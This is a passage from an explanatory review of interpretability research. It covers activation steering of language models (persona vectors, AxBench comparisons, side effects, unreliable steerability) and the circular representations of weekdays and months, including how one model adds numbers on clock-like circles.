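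The strength, α, has no natural scale. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) used a strength of 200 for a Qwen model and 2,000 for a Gemma model, both with vectors of length 1. The text becomes incoherent if α is too large, and nothing changes if it is too small. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* started with a wide range of strengths and kept only those that changed the rate of sycophancy while leaving at most 10 per cent of replies neither sycophantic nor honest, since a jump in such replies is a sign of damage.

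A steering experiment needs at least two measurements, one of the intended change and one of the effect on the model's other behaviour. If researchers measure only the intended change, they can improve the result by steering more strongly, even if this makes the model worse in other ways.

### Sycophancy, evil and hallucination

Multiple-choice questions are a narrow test of a trait. *Persona Vectors* (Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced an automated method that works with free-form answers. *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) used this method to compare ways of steering three models towards sycophancy, evil and hallucination (making things up).

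For each trait, the method generates 20 questions for training, 20 for evaluation, five instructions that ask for the trait and five that ask for its opposite. The model answers every training question ten times with each instruction, which gives 1,000 answers with the trait and 1,000 without it. Language models then judge the answers, and Heyman and Vandeputte discarded those that were incoherent or didn't follow the instruction. The persona vector is the difference between the two groups' mean activations. At test time, the model gets the evaluation questions without any instruction, so the vector alone has to produce the trait.

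Heyman and Vandeputte suspected that ordinary steering is too uniform. An instruction also changes the model's activations. To see how, they took answers that the model had written under an instruction, ran the same answers without it, and subtracted. For sycophancy, the instruction changed the activations strongly at some tokens and barely at others, whereas a persona vector adds the same amount everywhere. They therefore trained a method that learns both a direction and a strength for each token:

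strength at a token = ReLU(*w* · activation + *b*)

This is the same formula as the encoder of an SAE feature. Training adjusts *w*, *b* and the direction so that the steered activations match those the instruction produces.

The table shows trait scores from 0 to 100, averaged over the three traits. The first number in each cell is the score when the steering strength is set so that answers have a coherence of 80 out of 100. The second is the score when the answers are as coherent as answers to an instruction.

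| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, one layer | 46.1 / 28.9 | 49.8 / 30.2 | 74.8 / 34.8 |
| Trained vector, same strength everywhere, one layer | 79.3 / 57.4 | 89.0 / 50.1 | 71.6 / 48.8 |
| Trained vector, strength varies by token, one layer | 91.1 / 66.8 | 98.8 / 74.7 | 83.3 / 60.9 |
| Trained vectors, strength varies by token, all layers | 98.6 / 92.5 | 99.2 / 96.4 | 96.8 / 83.9 |
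| Instruction in the prompt | – / 91.5 | – / 95.7 | – / 71.6 |

The simple difference of means changes behaviour, but much less when the answers have to stay coherent. Training the vector helps, and at equal coherence, steering every layer beats the instruction in all three models, by about 1 point in the two Llama models and by 12 points in Qwen2.5-7B. Varying the strength matters less than the table suggests, because trained vectors with a constant strength did almost as well when Heyman and Vandeputte added them at every layer. A coherent answer may still be wrong, and these scores don't test whether steering damages the models' knowledge or reasoning.

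Traits differ in how easy they are to steer. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng and Emami (2026) computed persona vectors for 53 traits in two open models. They sorted the traits into those the model already shows, those that steering can bring out, and those that resist steering. Steering had its largest effects on hyperbole, hallucination and sycophancy, which the models don't normally show. Adding two vectors at once sometimes broke the output when both were for traits that steering had to bring out, but never when one was for a trait the model already showed.

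Steering also works better for some styles than for others. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) found that vectors for bullet points and for formal or informal tone were among the ten most effective in both models it tested. Vectors for rhyme, screenplay format and the third person were among the ten least effective. These three styles seem to require planning or consistency over many sentences, which may be hard to produce by adding the same vector throughout.

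### What a successful push shows

If adding a vector makes a model more sycophantic and adding random vectors of the same length doesn't, the vector's direction can influence sycophancy. As with clamping, though, the model may never use that direction when it is sycophantic without steering.

When a steered model gives a similar answer to an instructed one, that is weak evidence that it reached the answer in a similar way. Heyman and Vandeputte measured how far steered activations were from those that an instruction produces, on a scale where a perfect match scores 0 and the unsteered model scores 1. At the layer where they added a vector, single-layer methods scored above 1, which means the vector had moved the activations further from the instructed ones than they were without steering. In later layers the score fell below 1, so the model's own calculations partly compensated for the shift.

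Successful steering also does not show that the direction used is the only one that works. *Playing Devil's Advocate* tested vectors that were not built for sycophancy. Each was the difference between a model playing a role and the same model as an ordinary assistant. According to *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), vectors for roles associated with doubt and scrutiny achieved 68 to 98 per cent of a purpose-built vector's reduction in sycophancy. Their directions were largely unrelated to that of the sycophancy vector, and the model remained accurate when the user was right. Making a model more sceptical is presumably another way to stop it from giving in.

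A steering vector may also be mislabelled. A sycophantic answer and an honest answer often differ in whether the model agrees with the user, so the difference between them may represent agreement in general. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) found this problem in a vector derived from casually worded prompts, under which the model agreed sycophantically 93 per cent of the time. With neutral wording, the figure was only 5 per cent, so there was little sycophancy to remove. Steering against sycophancy still reduced agreement with *correct* statements by 30 per cent, compared with 3 per cent under casual wording. A test using only false claims would have missed this side effect.

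Better contrasts may solve part of the problem. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) computed a difference-of-means vector for each of three behaviours: sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and flattery. In Llama-3.1-8B and two Qwen3 models, adding the vector for sycophantic agreement increased that behaviour without affecting the other two. This is compatible with the earlier result, because a model may have separate directions for the three behaviours while a vector from a careless contrast mixes them.

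A probe can also find a direction that is useless for steering. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* describes an earlier study in which linear probes found sycophancy in the residual stream, the MLP blocks and the attention outputs. Steering along the residual-stream probes' directions failed, and steering worked only at some attention heads in the middle layers.

### AxBench: 500 concepts, two tests

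Most steering studies use a few concepts and their own measurements, which makes it hard to compare methods. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested a dozen methods on the same 500 concepts, in two Gemma-2 models and at two layers of each. The concepts came from published descriptions of SAE features. For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 answers that included it, such as an answer that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge. The Gemma model wrote another 72 answers without special instructions.

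The detection test measures how well a method recognises new passages that contain the concept. Some of the passages without the concept are deliberately difficult because they use a related word in another sense, such as a passage about a savings bank when the concept is river banks. The score is the AUC, so random guessing gives 0.5.

In the steering test, the model answers general instructions while the method pushes it towards the concept. A language model then rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction, and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

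score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/relevance + 1/fluency)

An answer with ratings of 2, 1 and 2 scores 3 / (0.5 + 1 + 0.5) = 1.5. If any rating is 0, the score is 0, so a good answer that doesn't mention the concept scores 0, as does nonsense that mentions it in every line. For each concept, Wu and colleagues used five instructions to choose the best of 14 steering strengths and another five to score that strength.

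The table averages the results over both models and all layers tested. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights, while LoReFT trains a small change to the activations. ReFT-r1, Wu and colleagues' method, trains a single direction to do well on both tests.

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | – | 0.741 |
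| Full fine-tuning (smaller model, 20 concepts) | – | 0.676 |
| LoRA | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature, chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature, chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The linear probe is nearly the best method for detection but nearly the worst for steering. Garg and colleagues' distinction between the vector that reads a concept and the vector that stores it predicts that a vector can do well at one task and poorly at the other, but it doesn't predict how large the gap will be. Similarly, choosing SAE features with labelled examples made detection much better and steering slightly worse.

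A classifier that only counted the words in each passage, with no access to the model's activations, scored 0.914, so the high detection scores are less impressive than they look. The difference of means scored 0.942. On the measure that Garg used for place names, it closes only about a third of the gap between the word-count classifier and a perfect score ((0.942 − 0.914) / (1 − 0.914)).

The design may also have made the difference of means perform worse in the steering test. GPT-4o-mini wrote the answers with the concept, Gemma wrote the ones without it, and the two sets responded to different instructions. Their difference would then include whatever distinguishes GPT-4o-mini's writing from Gemma's. The SAE scores have a different problem. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the automatic descriptions of features are often shallow or focused on single words, so an SAE feature may do poorly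 because it steers towards something other than its label.

### How the ranking changed

Some of the gap between steering and prompting came from how researchers had computed the vectors. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, trained vectors on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. In Heyman and Vandeputte's comparison at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, a single vector trained this way scored 0.892 and one trained to imitate a prompt's effect on the activations scored 0.903, compared with 0.322 for the difference of means. All three methods add one fixed vector at one layer, so a fixed direction can steer far better than the original results suggested.

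Heyman and Vandeputte's method for all layers beat prompting on both models, scoring 0.871 against 0.731 on the smaller one and 1.120 against 1.075 on the larger one. It scored higher because the answers expressed the concept more strongly, but on the smaller model they also became noticeably less relevant to the instructions.

SAE features steered better when researchers chose them differently. *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) scored each feature by whether it raises the probability of the tokens expected from it, and found that discarding low scorers improved steering. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, labelled features with posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, whose users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". They looked for features active in many tokens of posts with a given tag and in few tokens of other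 posts. On several of the site's forums, these features steered Gemma-2-9B about as well as LoRA had in *AxBench*.

Jørgensen and Hansen rightly call this a partial rebuttal. Prompting still did better, and its improvement with the new labels suggests that topics like baseball are easier than *AxBench*'s concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen also chose the steering strength separately for each feature. Even so, the result is notable because features chosen mainly for when they are active influenced what the model wrote.

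Fine-tuning also scored higher in later work. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) tried four learning rates for LoRA on Gemma-2-2B and reached 0.914, compared with about 0.64 in *AxBench*. If the two set-ups are otherwise comparable, a well-tuned LoRA beats every steering method above on that model.

Prompting is also less simple than it sounds. In *AxBench*, another language model wrote a prompt for each concept, and *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) reports that prompts made this way average 93 tokens.

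### Counting more of the damage

*AxBench* measures only two side effects, irrelevance and poor fluency. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, added tests of knowledge, mathematics, language understanding, social bias and truthfulness, among others. They compared 23 methods on the two Gemma-2 models. Every steering method that expressed the concepts more strongly than prompting also did more damage on average. For example, Heyman and Vandeputte's method for all layers raised the concept rating by 1.30 points on the larger model, with an average loss of 0.12 across measures rescaled to a common range. The ranking depends on how much weight each measure gets, and Yang and colleagues weighted eleven of them equally.

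They also tested whether vectors built from English text work when the instructions are in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish. The table shows changes in the ratings, which run from 0 to 2, for Gemma-2-2B. The first number is for English and the second for the other four languages.

| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written for the concept | 0.96 / 1.03 | 0.11 / 0.20 | 0.01 / 0.02 |
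| Fixed prompt with the concept filled in | 0.77 / 0.87 | 0.30 / 0.45 | 0.02 / 0.00 |
| LoRA | 1.08 / 1.12 | 0.30 / 0.47 | 0.03 / 0.06 |
| Heyman and Vandeputte's method, all layers | 1.31 / 1.34 | 0.48 / 0.58 | 0.07 / 0.05 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.68 / 0.67 | 0.32 / 0.56 | 0.21 / 0.40 |
| Difference of means | 0.31 / 0.31 | 0.27 / 0.61 | 0.26 / 0.58 |

The difference-of-means vector worked equally well for expressing the concepts in the other languages, but it did more than twice as much damage. Testing only the intended change would have made the vector appear to transfer perfectly. The method's main advantage is that it needs little data. A few examples produce much of the effect of all 144.

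Weak steering sometimes improved scores on unrelated tests, and reversing the vector removed the improvement or turned it into a decline. If steering only added noise, the vector's sign wouldn't matter. Yang and colleagues take this as evidence that the vectors overlap with other concepts, as one would expect if models store concepts in directions that aren't quite at right angles.

### Inputs that move the wrong way

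An average can also hide questions on which steering has the opposite of its intended effect. Suppose we use the logit difference to measure how strongly a model prefers the sycophantic answer while adding −1, 0 and 1 times the vector. For one question, the results are −2, 0 and 2. For another, they are 1, 0 and −1. The slopes are 2 and −1, and their average of 0.5 suggests that adding the vector makes the model modestly more sycophantic, even though it makes the model less sycophantic on the second question.

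Tan and colleagues showed in 2024 that this happens often. They measured slopes of this kind, which they call steerability, in Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat on 40 datasets about traits and opinions. Steerability varied widely between questions in every dataset, and in several datasets the vector had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half the questions.

Part of the variation came from the answer format. With some datasets, the models were easier to steer when the target answer was A, and with others when it was B, even though Tan and colleagues had balanced the letters so that the vectors wouldn't favour either. "Yes" and "No" made a similar difference. Balancing the data couldn't fix this, because the bias is in how the model responds to the vector. In many datasets, much of the variation remained unexplained.

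Datasets that were easy to steer in one model were usually easy to steer in the other, with a rank correlation of 0.77. This suggests that the difficulty comes more from the concept or the examples than from the model. Vectors usually still worked when Tan and colleagues added instructions to the prompt that encouraged or discouraged the trait, but they transferred less well when the added text changed the model's normal behaviour. This is a problem because people mostly want to steer models towards behaviour the models don't normally show.

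Later work has made the failures easier to predict. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that a vector is more reliable when the differences for individual pairs point in similar directions and when the activations with and without the trait are well separated. In the small example above, the differences (2, 5) and (4, 3) point roughly the same way. If they had been (2, 5) and (4, −5), their average would be (3, 0), which resembles neither. Researchers can check these conditions before steering. If the conditions aren't met, a single direction probably describes the trait poorly, and a larger α won't help.

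Instructions in the prompt can still limit the effect of steering. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) built vectors for the Big Five, the five broad traits psychologists use to describe personality. The vectors were useful for detecting traits, but their effect on behaviour depended strongly on context. When the prompt explicitly described a personality, the model followed the prompt and the vector had little influence.

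## Days of the week: why the model arranges them in a circle

A steering vector moves a model along a single direction, which suits traits such as sycophancy but not a cycle such as the days of the week. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that language models arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in order around circles. Researchers now have a good explanation of where such circles come from, but it is less clear what models do with them, because at least one model seems to answer questions about days and months by ordinary addition.

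### One feature or two?

The weekday circle counts against the linear representation hypothesis only if it is one feature, rather than two one-dimensional features that tend to appear together. To tell these cases apart, Engels and colleagues needed a definition of when several directions belong to one feature.

In their definition, a feature assigns a list of numbers to every input on which it is active. The feature is reducible if we can rotate and shift its coordinates so that they split into two parts with either of these properties:

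- The parts are statistically independent. Engels and colleagues suggest latitude and longitude as an example.
- The parts are never active together. If every breed of dog has its own direction, a text about a poodle uses one direction and a text about a beagle uses another.

If neither is possible, the feature is irreducible.

In the earlier example of seven days on a circle, if the first coordinate is 0.62, the day is Tuesday or Sunday, so the second coordinate must be 0.78 or −0.78. The coordinates are therefore far from independent, and rotating the axes doesn't make them independent. Most days also need both coordinates at once.

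Real activations rarely fit these definitions exactly, so Engels and colleagues used two indices to measure how closely they fit. The separability index is the mutual information between the two parts (how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other), at the rotation that makes it smallest. The mixture index is the largest share of points that have nearly the same value along some direction. On the weekday circle, at most two of the seven days share a value along any direction, as Tuesday and Sunday do above, so the mixture index is about 29 per cent. With ten equally common dog breeds, nine have the value 0 on the poodle direction, so the index is at least 90 per cent. An irreducible feature should have a high separability index and a low mixture index.

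Both measures describe only how the activations are distributed. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that their definition doesn't involve any intervention on the model.

### Circles in a dictionary

Engels and colleagues searched the dictionaries of sparse autoencoders for groups of features that together form an irreducible feature, rather than starting with labelled weekdays.

If an SAE had only two features for the plane of a circle, both would need to be active for almost every day of the week. The sparsity penalty discourages this, so a large SAE tends to learn many features that point to different parts of the circle. These features have similar decoder vectors, so the researchers could find them by grouping similar vectors. They then reconstructed activations using only the features in each group and looked at the result along its principal components, the directions in which it varies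 most.

In GPT-2 small, the researchers sorted about 25,000 features from layer 7 into 1,000 groups and inspected roughly half of the groups by eye. Three groups contained clear circles, one each for the days of the week, the months, and the years of the twentieth century. When the researchers ranked all 1,000 groups by a combination of the two indices, these three came 9th, 15th and 28th. The circles were clearest along the second and third principal components. The first component measured something like intensity, so the whole shape was closer to a cone.

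The search in Mistral 7B covered 65,536 features from layer 8. The researchers inspected about 2,000 of the roughly 2,700 groups of features and again found circles for days and months, but no other group that was obviously interesting and clearly irreducible. They don't know why they found so few. Such features may be rare, or the method may miss those that need more than two dimensions. The weekday circle is a good counterexample to the claim that every concept is a single direction, but it is weak evidence that many other concepts also need more than one direction.

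### Replacing Monday with Thursday

Engels and colleagues tested whether models use the circles by giving them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". They paired every starting day or month with every interval up to a full cycle.

| Model | Weekday questions correct (of 49) | Month questions correct (of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
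| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |

GPT-2 has the circles but does about as well as random guessing, so a model can arrange the days correctly without being able to count with them. Mistral's mistakes were mostly small, and 17 of its 19 wrong answers about months were one month too early.

The researchers then intervened on Mistral and Llama at the token that names the starting day or month:

1. They reduced the activations at that token to their five main principal components.
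2. They trained a linear probe to turn these into a position on a circle. For a weekday numbered from 0 to 6, this is (cos(2π × day/7), sin(2π × day/7)).
3. They replaced the position with that of another day, and replaced the rest of the activation with its average over all the prompts.

If we change Monday to Thursday in this way, the model should complete "Two days from Monday is" with "Saturday" instead of "Wednesday". The score is the logit of the original answer minus the logit of the new one, so it is negative when the new answer has the higher logit.

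In the early layers, changing the circle worked almost as well as copying the whole activation from a prompt with the other day. It usually worked better than copying only the five principal components. At layer 8 of Mistral, the average score on weekday questions was −2.58, which corresponds to a new answer about 13 times as probable as the old one. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where attention copies the day to the last token of the prompt.

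These probes used labels, so the labels could partly account for the circle. Engels and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment in the plane they had found by grouping SAE features. They still needed labels to mark each day's position in this plane, but not to find it. The score at layer 8 was −2.01, slightly worse than before, but this version transferred much better to other layers. At layer 6 it scored −2.32, while the ordinary probe from layer 8 scored 0.03 there.

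This is strong evidence that Mistral gets the day from this plane, but weaker evidence about how it calculates the answer, because later layers could identify "Thursday" from any arrangement of seven distinct points and then use that information in any way. The researchers also placed activations at many other positions in the plane, inside and outside the circle, and concluded that the angle determines the day. Engels and colleagues separately tested whether positions between two days mean anything, using phrases like "very late on Monday", and *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) tested this with sentences expressing hesitation between two days.

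Engels and colleagues also looked for the answer at the last token. At layer 25 of Mistral, they subtracted everything that a linear regression on the starting day and the interval could explain. What remained formed a very clear circle, ordered by the day of the *answer*. They suggested that the model might calculate with angles, as small networks trained only on modular arithmetic do. One such method, the "clock" algorithm, treats both inputs as turns of a clock hand. It uses the identity

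cos(*a* + *b*) = cos *a* × cos *b* − sin *a* × sin *b*

and a similar one for the sine. For five days after Friday, the hand starts at 4/7 of a full turn and moves by another 5/7. That makes 9/7, the same position as 2/7, which is Wednesday. The clock needs no extra step for passing Sunday.

### Why text produces a circle

Language models arrange the days in a circle without being told during training that the week is a cycle. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace circles like these to how often words occur near one another. They start with static word vectors, the older technique that Barenholtz compared with Llama-2, because these learn only from these frequencies.

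For words *i* and *j*, let *P*ᵢⱼ be the probability that they occur together, and let *P*ᵢ*P*ⱼ be what that probability would be if they were unrelated. The quantity that shapes the vectors is

*M*ᵢⱼ = (*P*ᵢⱼ − *P*ᵢ*P*ⱼ) / (½(*P*ᵢⱼ + *P*ᵢ*P*ⱼ))

Two words that occur together twice as often as chance would predict have an *M* value of 1/1.5, or about 0.67. Words that occur together as often as chance would predict have a value of 0, and words that never occur together have a value of −2. Training adjusts the word vectors so that the dot product of any two approximately matches their *M* value.

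The important assumption is translation symmetry, which here means that the value for two days depends only on the gap between them. Monday and Tuesday then have the same similarity as Thursday and Friday, or Sunday and Monday. Suppose the similarities are 4 for a day with itself, 3 for neighbours, 2 for a gap of two days and 1 for a gap of three. (Real values of *M* are never above 2, but whole numbers are easier to follow.)

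| | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mon | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Tue | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Wed | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Thu | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Fri | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Sat | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Sun | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Each row is the row above it shifted one place to the right, with the last number moved to the front. Mathematicians call this a circulant matrix.

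To find vectors with these dot products, we find the matrix's eigenvectors. An eigenvector is a pattern of seven numbers that the matrix multiplies by a single factor, called the eigenvalue. The simplest pattern gives every day the value 1. Every row of the matrix adds up to 16, so multiplying the matrix by this pattern gives 16 for every day, and the eigenvalue is 16.

Now take one cosine wave per week, (1, 0.62, −0.22, −0.90, −0.90, −0.22, 0.62). With unrounded values, Monday's row gives

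4 × 1 + 3 × 0.62 + 2 × (−0.22) + 1 × (−0.90) + 1 × (−0.90) + 2 × (−0.22) + 3 × 0.62 = 5.05

which is 5.05 times Monday's own value. Tuesday's row gives 3.15, which is 5.05 times Tuesday's value of 0.62. The same holds for the other five days, so this wave is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 5.05. For *k* waves per week, the general formula is

eigenvalue = 4 + 6 cos(2π*k*/7) + 4 cos(4π*k*/7) + 2 cos(6π*k*/7)

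The sine wave with the same number of waves per week has the same eigenvalue. It has to, because a sine is a cosine that starts at a different point in the week, and the matrix treats all starting points alike. Each eigenvalue except 16 therefore occurs twice:

| Pattern | Eigenvalue | Number of patterns | Radius of the circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same value for every day | 16 | 1 | – |
| One wave per week | 5.05 | 2 | 1.20 |
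| Three waves per week | 0.64 | 2 | 0.43 |
| Two waves per week | 0.31 | 2 | 0.30 |

We find a day's coordinate on each pattern by scaling the pattern to length 1, then multiplying the day's value by the square root of the pattern's eigenvalue. For the two patterns with one wave per week, the coordinates are 1.20 × cosine and 1.20 × sine, which place the seven days in order around a circle of radius 1.20. The constant pattern adds the same amount to every day, so subtracting the average removes it. The circle accounts for 2 × 5.05 out of 12, or 84 per cent, of the remaining variation, so a plot of the two main principal components shows a circle.

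The weaker pairs still affect the shape. For the months, the next wave bends the circle up and down into a saddle, which researchers compare to a Pringle.

### Months without other months

Karkada and colleagues tested the theory on English Wikipedia. Similarity between months did depend mostly on how many months apart they were, and it fell roughly exponentially with that distance. The word vectors for months formed a circle, as did the activations in Google's Gemma 2 2B. The theory predicted the relative strengths of the waves well, but usually not their absolute size.

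"May" was out of place among the static vectors because it is also a verb. It was also out of place in Gemma's activations when the researchers gave the model the word alone. With the prompt "The month of the year is May", the distortion faded as the activation passed through the layers.

Years don't form a cycle, so the theory predicts an open curve for them, and the researchers found one. The curve has kinks at the two world wars because the wars come up so often in Wikipedia that the years around them break the symmetry.

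These tests covered months, years and US states, but not weekdays. The theory plausibly applies to weekdays too, though they may be less symmetrical than months. For example, if texts mention Saturday and Sunday together more often than Tuesday and Wednesday, the days should form an uneven ring.

In a harder test, Karkada and colleagues removed the direct evidence of the months' order. They set the co-occurrence of every pair of months to the level expected by chance, so their data no longer showed January to be closer to February than to July. Word vectors with 1,000 dimensions still arranged the months in a circle, in the right order, because many other words are seasonal. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and the opposite is true of "beach". Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to restore the circle, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.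 The order of the months is therefore reflected in much of the vocabulary rather than in a small set of sentences.

*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion by studying superposition. In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues that stored five features as a pentagon, overlap between directions only caused error. That account explains regular shapes, but not why December is next to January.

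Prieto and colleagues used real text instead of made-up features. They took the 10,000 most common words in a collection of Wikipedia articles, leaving out words like "the", and recorded which ones occurred in each passage. They then trained a small network to compress this record into 1,000 numbers and restore it. The months formed a circle. Passages that mention December often mention Christmas too, so if the directions for the two words overlap, the presence of "December" helps the network restore "Christmas".

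The circle also depends on how many dimensions the network has. When a network was given 12 artificial features that were correlated in a cycle, it arranged them in a circle if it had fewer than six dimensions. With six to ten dimensions it put them in opposite pairs, and with 12 it gave each feature its own direction. So a network arranges correlated words in a circle only if something also pushes it to save space, such as a tight limit on its dimensions or a training penalty on large weights.

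The same reasoning applies to concepts unrelated to the calendar. Karkada and colleagues list hues among the concepts that earlier studies, including *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2025), found arranged in circles. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the proof to other kinds of symmetry and uses the extended proof to explain why language models represent celestial objects on a sphere.

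If word statistics alone produce the circle, we can infer little from it about how a model calculates. Months can form a circle even in static word vectors, which don't calculate anything.

### Six plus August

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B does the calculation. They gave it questions about months, weekdays and hours, as well as plain additions such as "6+8=". For intervals up to one full cycle, the model correctly answered 82 per cent of the month questions, 92 per cent of the weekday questions and 97 per cent of the hour questions.

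The researchers used distributed alignment search to find where the calculation happens. It trains a small set of directions so that swapping their contents between two prompts changes the answer in a predicted way. For instance, putting the starting month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should change the answer from June to December.

Just before the MLP block of layer 18, swapping the starting point or the interval at the last token of the prompt succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time. Just after this block, success for the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, while swapping the answer now worked almost perfectly. The block therefore seems to combine the two inputs. The same block seems to do this in all four tasks, including plain addition, which has no cycle.

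Feucht and colleagues then used the same kind of probe as Engels and colleagues to look for circles. They found one in layer after layer at the token that names the starting point. At the last token, they couldn't reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25, well after the model had combined the inputs.

This suggested that the model might be adding ordinary numbers. August is the eighth month, so six months after August would be 6 + 8 = 14, and only later would the model convert 14 into February. The researchers tested this by patching between tasks, within the directions they had found:

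- **From addition to months.** Copying the result of "6+8=" into any question about months should produce "February". For months, such patches succeeded about as often as the model normally answers correctly. For all three cyclic tasks, the success rate at layer 18 was at least 40 per cent.
- **From months to addition.** Copying the result of "six months after August" into an addition should produce "14". The model gave the predicted number, or that number plus 100, in more than 60 per cent of cases. It never answered with a month.

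The second patch is more revealing because it shows that at layer 18 the model hadn't yet reduced the sum to a month. Sums of 9 and 21 both give September, so they would be the same point on a circle of months, but the patched model gave different numbers for them.

The model's mistakes also fit this explanation. For "twenty months after October", the sum is 30 and the answer is June. Among month questions that the model got wrong, patching showed that it had computed the right sum in 63 per cent of the interventions. Within a single cycle, most mistakes occurred when the answer passed the end of the cycle, as in "two months after December". Passing the end requires an extra conversion if the model adds first, but not if it moves around the circle like a clock hand.

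### Several clocks at once

Llama-3.1-8B does use circles for the addition, but they have the wrong periods for a calendar. Feucht and colleagues trained probes on plain addition and found that the model represents a sum on circles with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. None of them has a period of 7 or 12. We can think of each as a clock on which the hand returns to the top after that many steps:

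| Period | Position of 6 | Position of 8 | Position of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 10 | 6 | 8 | 4 |
| 20 | 6 | 8 | 14 |

The short periods make it easier to tell neighbouring numbers apart. A clock with a period of 100 could distinguish all the sums up to 99 by itself, but 14 and 15 would be only 3.6 degrees apart on it, whereas they are on opposite sides of the clock with a period of 2.

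Rotating these circles to represent a different sum changed the model's answers to questions about months, weekdays and hours, although the researchers had trained the probes only on addition. But they had to enlarge the circles tenfold, which they take as a sign that the circles alone may not fully control the later layers. As with other strong steering, a change this large is weak evidence of what the model normally does.

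The evidence from single neurons doesn't have this problem. Feucht and colleagues identified 28 neurons in the MLP block of layer 18, about 0.2 per cent of the block, whose outputs point along the directions for the sum. Each neuron's activation rises and falls at a regular interval as the sum increases, and its output is added to the clock with the same period. Switching off all 28 lowered the model's accuracy on addition from 95 to 24 per cent, while switching off the rest of the block lowered it only to 86 per cent. The neurons that mattered for months and weekdays were all among the same 28. Switching off only the two that track whether a sum is odd or even moved probability from the correct month to the months next to it.

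### The number helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, had already described a similar system in three mid-sized language models. They found that the models represent numbers on a generalized helix. A simple helix has three coordinates:

position of *n* = (*n*, cos(2π*n*/10), sin(2π*n*/10))

The first coordinate rises steadily while the last two go around a circle once every ten numbers, so the numbers form a shape like a spiral staircase. For example, 4 and 14 are at the same angle but different heights. A generalized helix combines several circles with different periods. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add *a* and *b* with the clock algorithm, by combining the helices for *a* and *b* into a helix for their sum. Their interventions supported this most strongly for addition and subtraction, but the helix also affected modular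 arithmetic.

Unlike a circle of 12 months, a helix can represent a sum that runs past the end of the year, such as 14. This may be why Llama-3.1-8B uses its mechanism for numbers even for questions about months. That mechanism is also useful for many more tasks than a mechanism specific to one kind of cycle would be.

The two sets of interventions on days and months are compatible because they tested different steps. Engels and colleagues changed the activation at the word "Monday" and showed that the model reads the starting day from a circle. Feucht and colleagues found the same circle at that word, then followed the information to the last token, where the model adds numbers. The circle for the answer that Engels and colleagues saw at layer 25 of Mistral may likewise appear only after the addition. Engels and colleagues' suggestion that the model calculates with angles holds up fairly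 well, but in Llama-3.1-8B the angles belong to circles for decimal numbers, and the weekday circle seems only to represent the question and the answer.

Nobody has shown that Mistral works the same way, and Feucht and colleagues warn against assuming that their mechanism exists in other models. They left out questions that count backwards, such as which month is four months before July. They also did not study how the model turns 14 into February, although many of its mistakes seem to happen at that step.

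## Between Monday and Tuesday: whether the circle is continuous

The weekday circle consists of seven centroids and a curve that researchers draw through them. A smooth closed curve can pass through any seven points, so the curve alone doesn't show whether the stretch between Monday and Tuesday represents anything. It might represent the time of day, or uncertainty about which of the two days is right. It's also possible that no text ever produces an activation there.

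Whether the circle is continuous matters for steering, because moving an activation along the curve instead of straight across the circle takes it through every stretch between the days.

### A curve for activations and a curve for answers

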